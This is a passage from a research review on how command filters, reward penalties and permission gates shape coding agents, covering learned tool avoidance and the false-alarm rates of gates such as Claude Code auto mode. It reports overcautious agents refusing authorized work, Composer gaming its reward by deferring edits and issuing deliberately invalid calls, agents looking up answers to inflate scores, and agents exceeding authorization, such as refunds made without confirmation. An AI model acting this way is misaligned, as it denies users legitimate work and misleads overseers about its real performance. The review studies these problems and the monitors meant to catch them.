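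The Qwen result therefore shows that a narrow filter needn't stop an agent from learning to sustain long attempts. It can't show whether the attempts would have been better without the filter, because the agent trained without it learned to retrieve answers, which can raise the benchmark score without any improvement in programming. The team also didn't try a broader filter to see whether the growth would stop.

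A single refused command uses a smaller share of a longer attempt. Su and Wen give their agent six steps per task, so one refusal uses a sixth of them. For an agent that takes 130 turns, the share is less than 1%. An agent with more turns also has more chances to find an alternative, if there is one.

### Recursive deletion

There is less evidence on deletion than on git and networks. Five of the six filters are designed to stop agents from retrieving answers, which a ban on deletion wouldn't do.

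Su and Wen trained a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on ShellOps, their collection of tasks that involve finding information in files and editing them. Exact matches with the expected result rose from 7.1% for the untrained model to 26.5% on tasks that require editing files, and from 7.2% to 21.9% on tasks that combine editing with a written answer. An agent can therefore get considerably better at editing files without completing a recursive delete.

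The tests can't measure how the ban affected the agent's ability to delete, because the scores combine many kinds of file work and a few tasks that call for removing a folder would hardly affect the average. Each ShellOps task comes with a reference solution written as shell commands, so a developer could search those solutions for the blocked pattern. The share of tasks with a match would roughly estimate how often the ban interferes. That estimate would be too high if other commands could do the same job in some of those tasks, and too low if the makers had avoided tasks that need deletion.

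Su and Wen's training method could also make a refusal count more heavily against the blocked command. Like GRPO, it compares whole attempts, but at each turn it also compares the attempts that issued a similar command with all attempts that had reached the same point. If a filter refuses every recursive delete and the lost step lowers the score, this second comparison attributes the lower score to the delete. The agent may then learn to avoid deletion faster than it would under GRPO. The comparison is noisy with four attempts per task, and Su and Wen didn't test for this effect.

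### The missing experiment

None of the six projects trained the same model under both a strict and a loose filter and then tested its skill with deletion, the network or git. The Qwen team came closest by reporting performance with and without its blocker, but it measured benchmark success, which a model can inflate by looking up answers.

The main difficulty in such an experiment is preventing the loosely filtered agent from cheating. On public projects it can find the existing fixes, so the two agents would differ in how much they cheated as well as in which commands they practised. The tasks would have to come from private or newly written projects whose solutions have never been online, with no copy of the solution in the sandbox. The loose filter could then allow git, package installation and deletion without exposing the solutions.

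Enough of the training tasks would also have to require the blocked commands. If only 1% of them require a recursive delete, the two agents will have had almost the same practice, and finding no difference between them would be weak evidence about the filter's effect. A researcher could include equal numbers of tasks that require git history, a package installation, a deletion, or none of these. Tasks in the last group would show whether the filter also affects general programming.

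Ideally, an experiment would vary the three restrictions separately. One agent would train with all of them, one with none, and three more with a different restriction lifted for each. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a loss of git skill came from the blocked git commands or the closed network, since both limit what the agent gets to practise.

After training, every agent would take the same test on new projects with no filter. Besides success rates, the test should measure how often an agent deletes the wrong folder, since an agent that practised deletion may have learned to check first or may only have become quicker to delete. A second test with the strict filter on would show which agent is better for a developer who plans to keep the filter in the finished product.

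The differences may be small, and reliably detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes roughly 1,500 independent attempts per agent when success rates are around 60%. Training is also partly random, so each condition needs several training runs. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for its larger model, which makes ten or fifteen runs at that scale unlikely. The *Agent Lightning v1.0* recipe uses a 9-billion-parameter model and about 6,000 tasks, and its code is public, so an experiment of that size seems feasible. It would need new tasks, because solutions to the existing ones are online.

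The test should also include the starting model. Suppose the starting model completes 50% of the git tasks, the loosely filtered agent 65% and the strictly filtered agent 50%. The strict filter would then have kept the agent from improving. If the strictly filtered agent completed only 35%, training behind the filter would have weakened a skill the model already had.

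## When agents learn to avoid a tool instead of using it well

An agent may keep trying a forbidden command if a filter blocks it without penalty, but an agent can also learn to avoid a tool altogether. If using the tool often leads to refusals or a lower reward, and the agent loses little reward by doing without it, training favours avoidance. The agent may then keep avoiding the tool after the developer removes the filter, even on tasks where the tool is the right choice. Most of the evidence for this comes from rewards, penalties and training examples that discouraged tool use in a similar way, rather than from filters themselves.

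### When avoidance pays

Take the earlier example in which an agent solves 90% of certain tasks if it can delete files and 50% with the best workaround. Suppose the filter wrongly blocks a deletion with probability f, and each refusal costs the agent k in reward, through an explicit penalty or through lost turns. After a refusal, the agent falls back on the workaround. On average, trying to delete earns

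0.9(1 − f) + (0.5 − k)f

and going straight to the workaround earns 0.5. Trying is therefore the better choice only if

0.4(1 − f) > kf

If the filter blocks half of all deletions, the agent still does better by attempting them as long as the penalty for a refusal is below 0.4. If it blocks 90%, a penalty of 0.05 is enough to make avoiding deletions the better choice, and if it blocks every deletion, any penalty is enough.

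Avoiding deletion is the right policy for an agent that will always work behind this filter. But if the developer lifts the filter, an agent that keeps using the workaround is less capable than it could be.

An agent may know how to restore a file with git and still choose not to. A developer can distinguish this avoidance from a missing skill by measuring how often the agent picks the tool on its own, and then how often it succeeds when told to use it. The first measurement alone, such as the drop in git lookups that Song and colleagues saw after RL, isn't enough to tell the two apart.

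### Composer and the edits it put off

Cursor, which makes a code editor, ran into avoidance while training its coding model, Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company trains the model on real use. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, and can release the next version about five hours later.

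Part of the reward for Cursor's Composer model came from the edits it made. Bad edits could lower the reward, but the model wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. The team noticed through monitoring that the editing rate had fallen steeply and changed the reward function, which stabilised the rate.

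Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula, but a hypothetical reward shows how this can happen. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question earns 0. If the user keeps an edit with probability p, the edit earns 2p − 1 on average, so the model gets more reward by asking whenever p is below 50%, even when the request is clear. Subtracting 0.5 for each unnecessary question would lower that threshold to 25%.

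Composer avoided edits because of its reward. Nothing blocked them, so the case doesn't show how often filters lead to avoidance. But the model could lose reward by acting and not by doing nothing. A filter that penalizes the agent each time it blocks a command creates the same imbalance for those commands. Agents probably won't learn to avoid editing on repair tasks scored pass or fail, since an agent that edits nothing fails the tests. The tools at risk are those, such as deletion or git, that have a passable substitute.

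Composer also found an earlier loophole that is more directly relevant to filters. The team originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the negative reward. The team closed the loophole by counting these calls as negative examples.

A trainer could open the same loophole by discarding every rollout that contains a refused command, to avoid blaming the agent for the filter's mistakes. The agent could then learn to issue a forbidden command whenever a task looked hard. Counting every refusal as a failure closes the loophole but also penalizes legitimate commands that the filter wrongly refused. To avoid both problems, the trainer would have to discard only the rollouts in which the filter was wrong, which would require a second, more accurate check on the refusals.

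Cursor caught the problem with editing because it tracked how often the model edits. A measure of edit quality could have missed it. For example, Cursor also measures whether the agent's edits stay in the user's code, and a model can raise that score by making only safe edits.

### Penalties for using tools

Some researchers deliberately discourage tool use, usually by capping the number of calls or penalising each one, because RL can also teach a model to call tools for questions as simple as 1 + 1. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) call this tool abuse in *Learning When Not to Act*. They warn that a strong penalty early in training may stop the model from exploring tools, so that it learns to avoid them instead of learning when they help.

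Their own method, EAPO, makes the penalty depend on how hard the question is. For each question, the trainer samples 16 rollouts and disables the tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the model can answer unaided. It then multiplies the reward of each rollout by

d + (1 − d) · e^(−β(c − c_min))

where d is the share of the 16 rollouts that failed, c is the number of tool calls in this rollout, c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1 and a correct rollout made two more calls than necessary. If 14 of the 16 rollouts were correct, it keeps about 24% of its reward. If only two were correct, it keeps about 89%. EAPO also adjusts how strongly the update weights individual tokens, according to the model's confidence in them.

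Chen and colleagues gave three models a search tool and a Python interpreter, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and four that require looking up facts. The table shows average scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The score for factual questions is F1, which measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one. Reinforce++, like GRPO, is a general RL method, while ToolStar, ARPO and AEPO are designed for agents with tools.

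| Training method | Mathematics, accuracy | Mathematics, calls per question | Factual questions, F1 | Factual questions, calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.2 | 0.96 | 46.8 | 2.87 |
| Reinforce++ | 61.0 | 1.12 | 44.9 | 2.03 |
| ToolStar | 59.4 | 1.32 | 37.3 | 4.27 |
| ARPO | 62.8 | 1.05 | 41.2 | 2.05 |
| AEPO | 62.2 | 1.10 | 44.3 | 4.52 |
| EAPO | 63.5 | 0.99 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

EAPO scored highest on both factual and mathematics questions. It made fewer tool calls than GRPO on factual questions and slightly more in mathematics. Across all nine benchmarks, the three models scored 7% to 10% higher with EAPO than with GRPO and made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls. Training can therefore discourage some tool use without producing a model that avoids tools when it needs them.

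The results don't test the warning about strong early penalties. Chen and colleagues direct it at OTC, an earlier method that rewards models for making fewer calls, but they leave OTC out of the comparison. The closest evidence is an experiment that varied β, in which a moderate penalty improved performance and a very large one reduced accuracy. β made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps. The model still failed most questions then, so d was close to 1 and EAPO's penalty almost vanished. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of a strong early penalty.

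Another of their experiments came closer to producing avoidance. Removing the adjustment for confidence cut the model's calls per question on HotpotQA, one of the factual benchmarks, from 1.99 to 1.48, and its F1 fell from 54.1 to 51.4. Removing the penalty instead raised calls to 3.49 and lowered F1 to 51.2. The losses were similar whether the model called too little or too much, though average call counts don't show whether it skipped calls it needed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this properly would take a set of questions ranging from easy to hard.

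A command filter has no equivalent of d, so it blocks a needed action on a hard task just as it blocks an unnecessary one on an easy task. EAPO also blocks tools, but only in a few rollouts, so the trainer can compare attempts with and without them. Chen and colleagues found that this barely slowed training. A filter that blocks a command in every rollout makes that comparison impossible.

### Lessons in refusal that spread to legitimate calls

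Training examples can also teach agents to avoid tools. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) trained small models to imitate good tool use in a simulated office with email, calendar and task-list tools. About 70% of the examples came from public collections, and some of those contained stock refusals in which an assistant wrote that it lacked access to a tool.

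The main model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, learned the refusals. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 31.4% on one group of tests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which measures whether a model calls the right function correctly. The original model called a function on all 400 simple Python questions, but the trained model made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those it wrote that it had no access to the tool it had just received. It still completed more than 99% of office tasks like those in its training, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no problem.

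Kovalenko and Redchych then removed 1,751 examples with stock refusals, about 8% of the data, and limited the number of other public examples that began without a call. Accuracy recovered to 84.8%. But when none of the available functions fitted the request, the model now declined to call one 75.0% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the original model.

Next, they tried to teach the model when to decline by removing the needed tool from 10% of the office tasks, so that declining was the correct answer. On a harder set of office tasks, success rose from 81.5% to 83.7%, mainly because the model stopped replying to people who had never written. In an online shop with tools it had never seen, success fell from 82.6% to 77.9%. The model made fewer calls there, as if it had learned to do less in general, but it wasn't more careful with the calls it made. The number of payments, cancellations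 and refunds it made without asking the user rose from 24 to 42 over 547 tasks.

The effect was much stronger in a smaller model, Falcon3-3B. With the added training in declining, its calls per shopping task fell from 6.2 to 0.01, and its success rate fell from 35.4% to 17.4%.

Training against specific bad calls caused a narrower loss. The researchers trained the model to avoid mistakes such as making several single calls where one combined call would do. Under one training method, success at adding several items to a shopping cart fell from 96% to 30%, and success across all shopping tasks fell from 83.7% to 62.9%. The model called irrelevant functions more often than before, so it hadn't become reluctant to use tools. It seems to have become less likely to make calls that resembled the ones it had learned to avoid. If command filters have a similar effect, penalising `rm -rf src` could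 also make an agent less likely to run `rm -rf build`.

#### Refusals in text

Agents can learn to avoid a tool even when their training examples include no tool calls. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven models a tool that fetches a web page. Harmful requests asked the model to use a page for a harmful purpose, and benign ones asked for a summary of the same page. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers, none of which involved a tool call.

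| Model | Tool use on benign requests after training | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Hermes-3, Mistral-Nemo-12B | 94.9% to 99.0% | Tool use on harmful requests fell by 20 to 62 percentage points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | Tool use on harmful requests also fell |
| Granite-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | Stopped | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Broke down | The model repeated tool-call tokens |

Before training, every model called the tool on at least 95% of the benign requests, and Llama-3.2-3B called it on all of them. After training, Llama-3.2-3B skipped about one in five of these calls. The calls were necessary because the model needs the tool to summarize a page it hasn't seen.

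The refusals may not be the cause, because the harmless examples also showed the model answering in plain text. It may have learned to answer without tools, or partly forgotten how to write a tool call. Training the same models on harmless examples alone would help separate these explanations. Nawal and colleagues used one recipe and one training run per model, and they don't treat the failed runs as evidence about refusal training. The results do show that a developer has to measure legitimate calls separately, because a fall in harmful calls can also mean that the model has stopped using the tool altogether.

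### Teaching refusal without losing legitimate work

Other training methods have taught models to refuse while maintaining or improving their useful work. Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) developed one such method, MOSAIC, in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*. At each step, the agent plans, can write out a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives a final answer or refuses the task. Because refusing is one of the agent's actions, RL can reward or discourage it.

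The trainer samples four rollouts per task, and a language model compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate one. Each rollout earns a point for every comparison it wins and half a point for a tie. The training tasks include harmless ones, where a needless refusal can lose to a rollout that did the work. The scoring therefore penalizes not acting, which Composer's reward did not do.

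The table shows results on two benchmarks that weren't used for training, both before and after the agents were trained. The refusal rates come from AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones, and the completion rates come from the harmless tasks in Agent Security Bench.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks | Refused harmless tasks | Completed harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
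| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

The drop in completed tasks for Qwen2.5-7B is probably due to chance, since six further training runs averaged 92%. The model's accuracy on a test of harmless multi-turn tool use also rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. It is the clearest case of a model that refused harmful tasks more often without completing fewer legitimate ones.

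Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks, and training cut that rate by more than half. But training made the model more willing to act in general, so it also refused fewer harmful tasks and became more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads.

For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, completion nearly doubled on one benchmark while needless refusals rose on the other, so whether the model seemed better or worse at harmless work would have depended on which measure was used. The gain may also have little to do with refusal. Training penalized long turns, and the model's turns on AgentHarm became about a quarter as long, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't train a version without the penalty for comparison.

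When Kovalenko and Redchych trained a model on better examples of when to decline, it got better at judging whether a tool fitted a request but worse at asking before an irreversible step. They replaced 1,500 public examples with requests for which the model had a tool on the right topic that couldn't do the job. The model then declined 89.6% of irrelevant requests, the same as the original, and its accuracy on requests that needed a call rose slightly. In the online shop, however, its success rate fell by 8.8 percentage points, and the number of payments, cancellations and refunds it made without confirmation rose from 24 to 64.

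### Does the habit fade?

In principle, RL can undo avoidance once the filter is removed, because a rollout that uses the tool now does better than the others in its group. But recovery would be slow if the agent rarely tried the tool, and it couldn't start this way if the agent never tried it.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests whether trained caution survives later training for helpfulness. The experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and a second one scores the agent separately for safety and helpfulness. Plaut trained four models on pairs of recorded attempts, teaching them to prefer the attempt with the higher score. Some models trained for safety and then helpfulness, and others in the reverse order.

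To measure how much caution survived, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Persistence averaged 84%, with individual results between 64% and 105%. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, for example, 84% persistence would mean a score of 2.34 after both. In the reverse order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived the later safety training, averaging 11% with one training setting and 4% with another.

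One task shows this caution. A user asked the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but didn't give the new dose. Before safety training, a Qwen2.5 model guessed a dose and changed the record. After training, it asked the user for the dose. Composer also learned to ask before acting, but in this task the question was necessary because the request left out the dose.

Plaut's result suggests that general training for helpfulness may not be enough to restore a tool that an agent has learned to avoid. The scores measure what the agent chose to do, not what it could have done if instructed, so they don't show that it lost any skill. Much of the agent's caution was also appropriate, whereas avoiding a useful tool lowers its success. Tool avoidance might therefore be easier to reverse with later training that rewards success on tasks where the tool helps. Plaut also can't rule out that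 the helpfulness training was simply ineffective.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond when their tools change after training. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to use 12 tools to look up places, distances and ticket prices. One version learned by imitating correct solutions and the other through RL.

In the test most similar to lifting a filter, agents were given new tools that each did the work of two old ones. The RL agent used the new tools and completed tasks with fewer calls, while the imitation-trained agent tended to stick to the longer sequence. An agent trained with RL can therefore start using a tool it never practised with. But the agent had never been refused or penalized for using the new tools, so the test doesn't show whether learned avoidance fades.

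Lv and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping a familiar tool's name but changing its description to forbid its old use. For the tool that looks up adult ticket prices, this change cut the accuracy of the imitation-trained agent, after 400 steps of training, from about 81% to 37%. The RL agent held up better in these tests. A habit from training can override the current instructions, at least when the habit is to use a tool. If a habit of avoiding a tool is equally hard to override, telling an agent that it may now delete files won't be enough to make it do so.

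As training went on, both agents became less able to find an alternative when a tool returned an empty result. Avoidance might also become harder to change with longer training. If so, the developer could correct it more easily by lifting the filter partway through training rather than only at release.

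## False alarms of command filters and permission gates, measured on finished agents

Nearly all published error rates for filters come from agents that had finished training. These studies measure how often a filter refuses legitimate work and how much the refusals hurt the performance of an agent that is no longer learning. An agent in training would try different actions under the same filter, so developers can't apply the figures directly to training.

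### How researchers count false alarms

The simplest measure is the false-positive rate per call, the share of legitimate actions that the filter blocks. To compute it, someone has to label every action as legitimate or not. The rate also counts a needlessly blocked `ls` the same as a blocked command that the task depends on.

Researchers can compare how many harmless tasks an agent completes with and without a filter. The difference is the number of tasks lost to refusals, not counting those the agent still completes by retrying or finding another way.

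An agent can also hold back when nothing blocks it. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, define over-refusal in a way that separates this from ordinary failure. An attempt counts as over-refusal if it meets three conditions:

- The task is harmless and authorized, and the agent fails to complete it.
- At some step, the agent refuses, stops, gives a useless reply or avoids a safe action that the task requires.
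- At that step, the agent could have taken a safe action that still allowed it to complete the task.

The record of the attempt must also show that the agent misjudged what was safe or permitted. In the running example, an agent is over-refusing if it leaves the stale `build` folder alone because deletion looks dangerous, but lacks skill if it never realises the old files are the problem. If a filter refuses every way of clearing the folder, the third condition fails and the filter caused the loss.

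The researchers tested agents on pairs of tasks that share the same tools and similar steps. In each pair, one task looks risky but is authorized, and the other looks routine but requires something forbidden. GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorized ones.

Some of the failures behind that completion rate come from lack of skill, but two comparisons suggest that caution explains many of them. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while an "uncensored" version of it completed 90.2%. The uncensored version was less safe on the forbidden tasks, however, scoring 66.4% instead of 97.4%. When Yang, Mi and colleagues used a second model to correct GPT-5.5's reasoning before each action, its completion rate doubled to 57.8% and its safety on the forbidden tasks stayed the same.

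A filter can add to this caution. The researchers also tried GuardAgent, which writes a program to check the agent's tool calls. It lowered completion from 28.7% to 18.2% for GPT-5.5 and from 38.5% to 26.8% for a smaller model. Completion barely changed for a third model and rose by about 2 percentage points for a fourth.

### Auto mode on real traffic

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a permission gate in everyday use. File reads and edits inside the project run without a check. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output.

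The classifier first outputs a one-word verdict, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it processes the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.

Anthropic tested the gate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of legitimate calls, and the full pipeline blocked 0.4%, so the second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms. However, the second stage also cleared some actions that the gate should have blocked. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

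Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls include the reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-positive rate among the calls the classifier checks is higher than 0.4%.

Anthropic's August 2026 figures mostly concern misses. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one permission prompt per session was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against synthetic attacks, its miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't publish a new false-positive rate, so it isn't clear whether the stronger classifier also blocks more legitimate work.

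The closest substitute for a false-alarm rate comes from Gusto, an Anthropic customer, where about 10% of sessions included a refusal. Anthropic cites this as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But the count combines correct and mistaken refusals, so it can't show that legitimate tasks weren't slowed.

### How small error rates add up

If a filter wrongly blocks each legitimate call with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of making n calls without a false block is

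(1 − f)^n

At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, about 33% of 100-call runs and 87% of 500-call runs have at least one false block. With only the first stage of auto mode, which has an 8.5% rate, almost every 100-call run would have several.

The errors may not be independent. If they were, a rate of 0.4% per call would give a 26-call session a 10% chance of a false block, which matches the share of Gusto's sessions with any refusal. If Gusto's sessions are typically longer than 26 calls, either its false-positive rate is lower or the errors are concentrated in a few sessions.

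A false block doesn't have to end the run. Auto mode returns the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach. According to Anthropic, a false positive leads to a single retry, and the agent usually finds another way. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands over to a person, or ends the process if the agent is running unattended.

### Why the same gate scores 0.4% and 37%

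*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 tasks with ambiguous permissions. The tasks involved cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The researchers varied how clearly the request identified its target, how much the action could affect and how risky the environment was.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the gate blocked 22 of 111 authorized actions, or 19.8%. The rate was 9.2% in low-risk environments and 34.8% in high-risk ones. The gate also missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization.

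The false-positive rate depends on which authorized actions it includes. Many of them were file edits that never reached the classifier. The same 22 false blocks are 31.9% of the authorized actions that did reach it.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents on the same 128 tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026). Claude Code blocked 37% of authorized actions, Qwen Code 31% and Codex 10%. On a different set of tasks that test resistance to instructions planted by an attacker, the rates were 12%, 13% and 0.7%, respectively.

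Ambiguous requests explain much of this gap. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for certain tickets without saying whose files it may delete. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the gate has no access to that rule. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope and resubmitted the same actions, false blocks fell from 42% to 2% for Claude Code, from 29% to 2% for Qwen Code and from 10% to 3% for Codex. The gates also missed far fewer forbidden actions.

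The table collects the rates for auto mode.

| Actions tested | Share of legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' everyday calls | 0.4% |
| Tasks with planted instructions | 12% |
| Ambiguous tasks, all authorized actions | 19.8% |
| Ambiguous tasks, only actions that reached the classifier | 31.9% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November retest | 37% |
| Same actions as in the retest, with the permitted scope stated | 2% |

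The tests also used different versions of the product and its classifier, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But a single gate could produce both the lowest and the highest rate. If 1% of everyday calls were as ambiguous as those in the retest, and the gate wrongly blocked 37% of them and none of the others, its overall rate would be 0.37%.

Changing the model behind the gate can affect false alarms just as much. Yang, Zhou and colleagues re-sent Claude Code's recorded requests to a more capable model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused all the second-stage requests. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so false blocks rose from 23 to 134 among the 224 authorized actions from the tasks with planted instructions.

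### Commands that look the same but do different things

For *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so the text of the request and command can't reveal whether the action is harmful.

Auto mode, using an OpenAI model as its classifier, blocked the needed command in 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks still ended in damage. A stricter gate that read the entire conversation cut the damage to 17.6% but blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When this gate read only the command, it blocked 52.0% of the safe twins, and 44.1% of the dangerous tasks ended in damage. Giving it more text made it block more commands without making it much better at telling the twins apart.

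The researchers also tested the agent on 682 programming tasks where the obvious approach causes harm, such as leaking a password. Without an approval step, the agent completed 57.4% of the tasks safely, and 19.7% ended in harm. With auto mode, those shares fell to 44.0% and 14.8%.

The 13-point drop in completed tasks may partly come from the surrounding software, because auto mode ran inside Claude Code and the unprotected agent did not. The same agent completed 54.1% of tasks inside Claude Code with a filesystem that records changes for review and never blocks a command. This suggests the gate caused roughly 10 points of the drop. Some of those blocks were probably correct, since every task in this set contains a real danger.

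### What refusals cost in completed tasks

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based gate on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that the gate enforces them exactly as written. One rule requires the customer to confirm an exchange before the agent makes it.

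Five Qwen models each attempted 278 tasks in each of three conditions: with no gate, with a gate that reported only that a call had not run, and with a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

| Model | No gate | Bare refusals | Explained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
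| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All models | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Bare refusals lowered success by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.8-point drop with explained refusals could easily be due to chance, and so could the 2-point difference between the two kinds of refusal.

The results for single models are less reliable. The largest model did worst with explanations, but on 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare refusals, the run with explanations contained no refusals. The difference on those tasks must therefore have another cause, such as random variation between runs.

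Blocked calls fell from 983 with bare refusals to 719 with explanations, which is better evidence that explanations help. The share of refused actions that agents later carried out correctly also rose, from 5.5% to 9.1%.

The lower success rates don't measure false positives alone, because most of the blocked calls broke one of the benchmark's rules. However, 164 of the 1,702 blocked calls broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy. Another 72 failed because of faults in the software connecting the gate to the environment.

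Sankar and colleagues also tried a much stricter policy on a second benchmark, where attackers try to plant instructions. The agent could read data but not change anything. The success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for direct attacks, but also from 53.1% to 12.5% for harmless tasks. In the phone-company tasks, which rarely require changes, task success stayed at about 75%.

This policy reduced success rates more for more capable agents. The largest model's success rate on harmless tasks fell by 57 points, from 74.9% to 18.1%. The smallest model's fell by 10 points, from 20.2% to 10.3%, because it could complete few of the tasks even without the policy.

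### One gate, two settings

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) tested a gate that combines fixed rules, a text classifier and a language model. The test included 50 ordinary development actions, such as installing packages, building a project and sending email. The gate blocked none of them with its default settings and 18 with its maximum-security settings.

The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It had been trained to detect malicious instructions in text, and it misclassified ordinary file operations, emails and web requests as attacks with complete confidence. By default, seven types of action prone to this error skip the classifier and go to the language model instead. The language model caused the other four false blocks, on commands it couldn't assess without more context. Fokou notes that these four might not recur in another run.

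The stricter settings blocked all 280 attacks in the test, three more than the default, but they also blocked 18 legitimate actions. The default's record of blocking none of 50 legitimate actions is uncertain, because a filter with a 5.8% false-positive rate would still have a 5% chance of achieving it. Fokou also refined the rules after early tests exposed gaps, so the gate may do worse on actions it hasn't been tested on.

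### Sandboxes too tight for the work

Sandboxes can produce false positives without evaluating any command. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports and found 41 in which a sandbox was unsuited to the agent's work. Some sandboxes prevented agents from testing a project, building it or using the computer's graphics processor. Agents also often need files outside the project folder, because programs read the user's settings and package managers install files in shared folders.

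When a command fails inside a sandbox, some products offer to rerun it without protection. Repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off altogether, so a sandbox that is too strict can end up providing no protection.

### When a shield raises success

Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates*, found that a shield can also help an agent finish its task. Their agent had to change a protected file, but only after reading other files for confirmation. The shield used logs of earlier runs to estimate the risk of each action and blocked those that could lead to irreversible harm. The agent then had to propose another action, and the attempt ended after four blocked actions in a row.

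| Model | Success without the shield | Success with the shield | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |

The 3-billion-parameter model tended to give itself write access before it had confirmation. When the shield blocked this step, the model went back for the confirmation and could then finish the task. The smallest model always opened with the same forbidden command and never succeeded. The largest model never made this mistake, and the shield blocked it only when it tried to make deletions that an attacker had requested.

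The shield helped because its refusals were correct and the agent had a permitted next step. It forbade only about 4% of possible combinations of situation and action, and none that the task required, so the result isn't evidence that false positives are harmless. Refused calls also didn't count towards the 10-step limit, whereas a coding agent in training usually loses a turn with each refusal.

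### What carries over to training

The causes of false positives probably carry over better than the rates. One cause is that the request doesn't mention the action. Auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user permits it. In the running example, the bug report never mentions the `build` folder, so such a gate would have little reason to allow `rm -rf build`. It would probably allow `pip install` if the project's requirements list the missing package, because auto mode makes an exception for listed packages.

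The rates depend on which actions the agent proposes. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, the same shield was used with a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one, and it blocked over six times as many of the smaller model's calls per 100 executed. An agent in training is likely to try more unusual commands than a finished one. If ambiguous calls rose from 1% to 5% of all calls in the earlier calculation, the false-positive rate would rise from 0.37% to 1.85%. The share of 100-call runs without a false block would then fall from 69% to about 15%.

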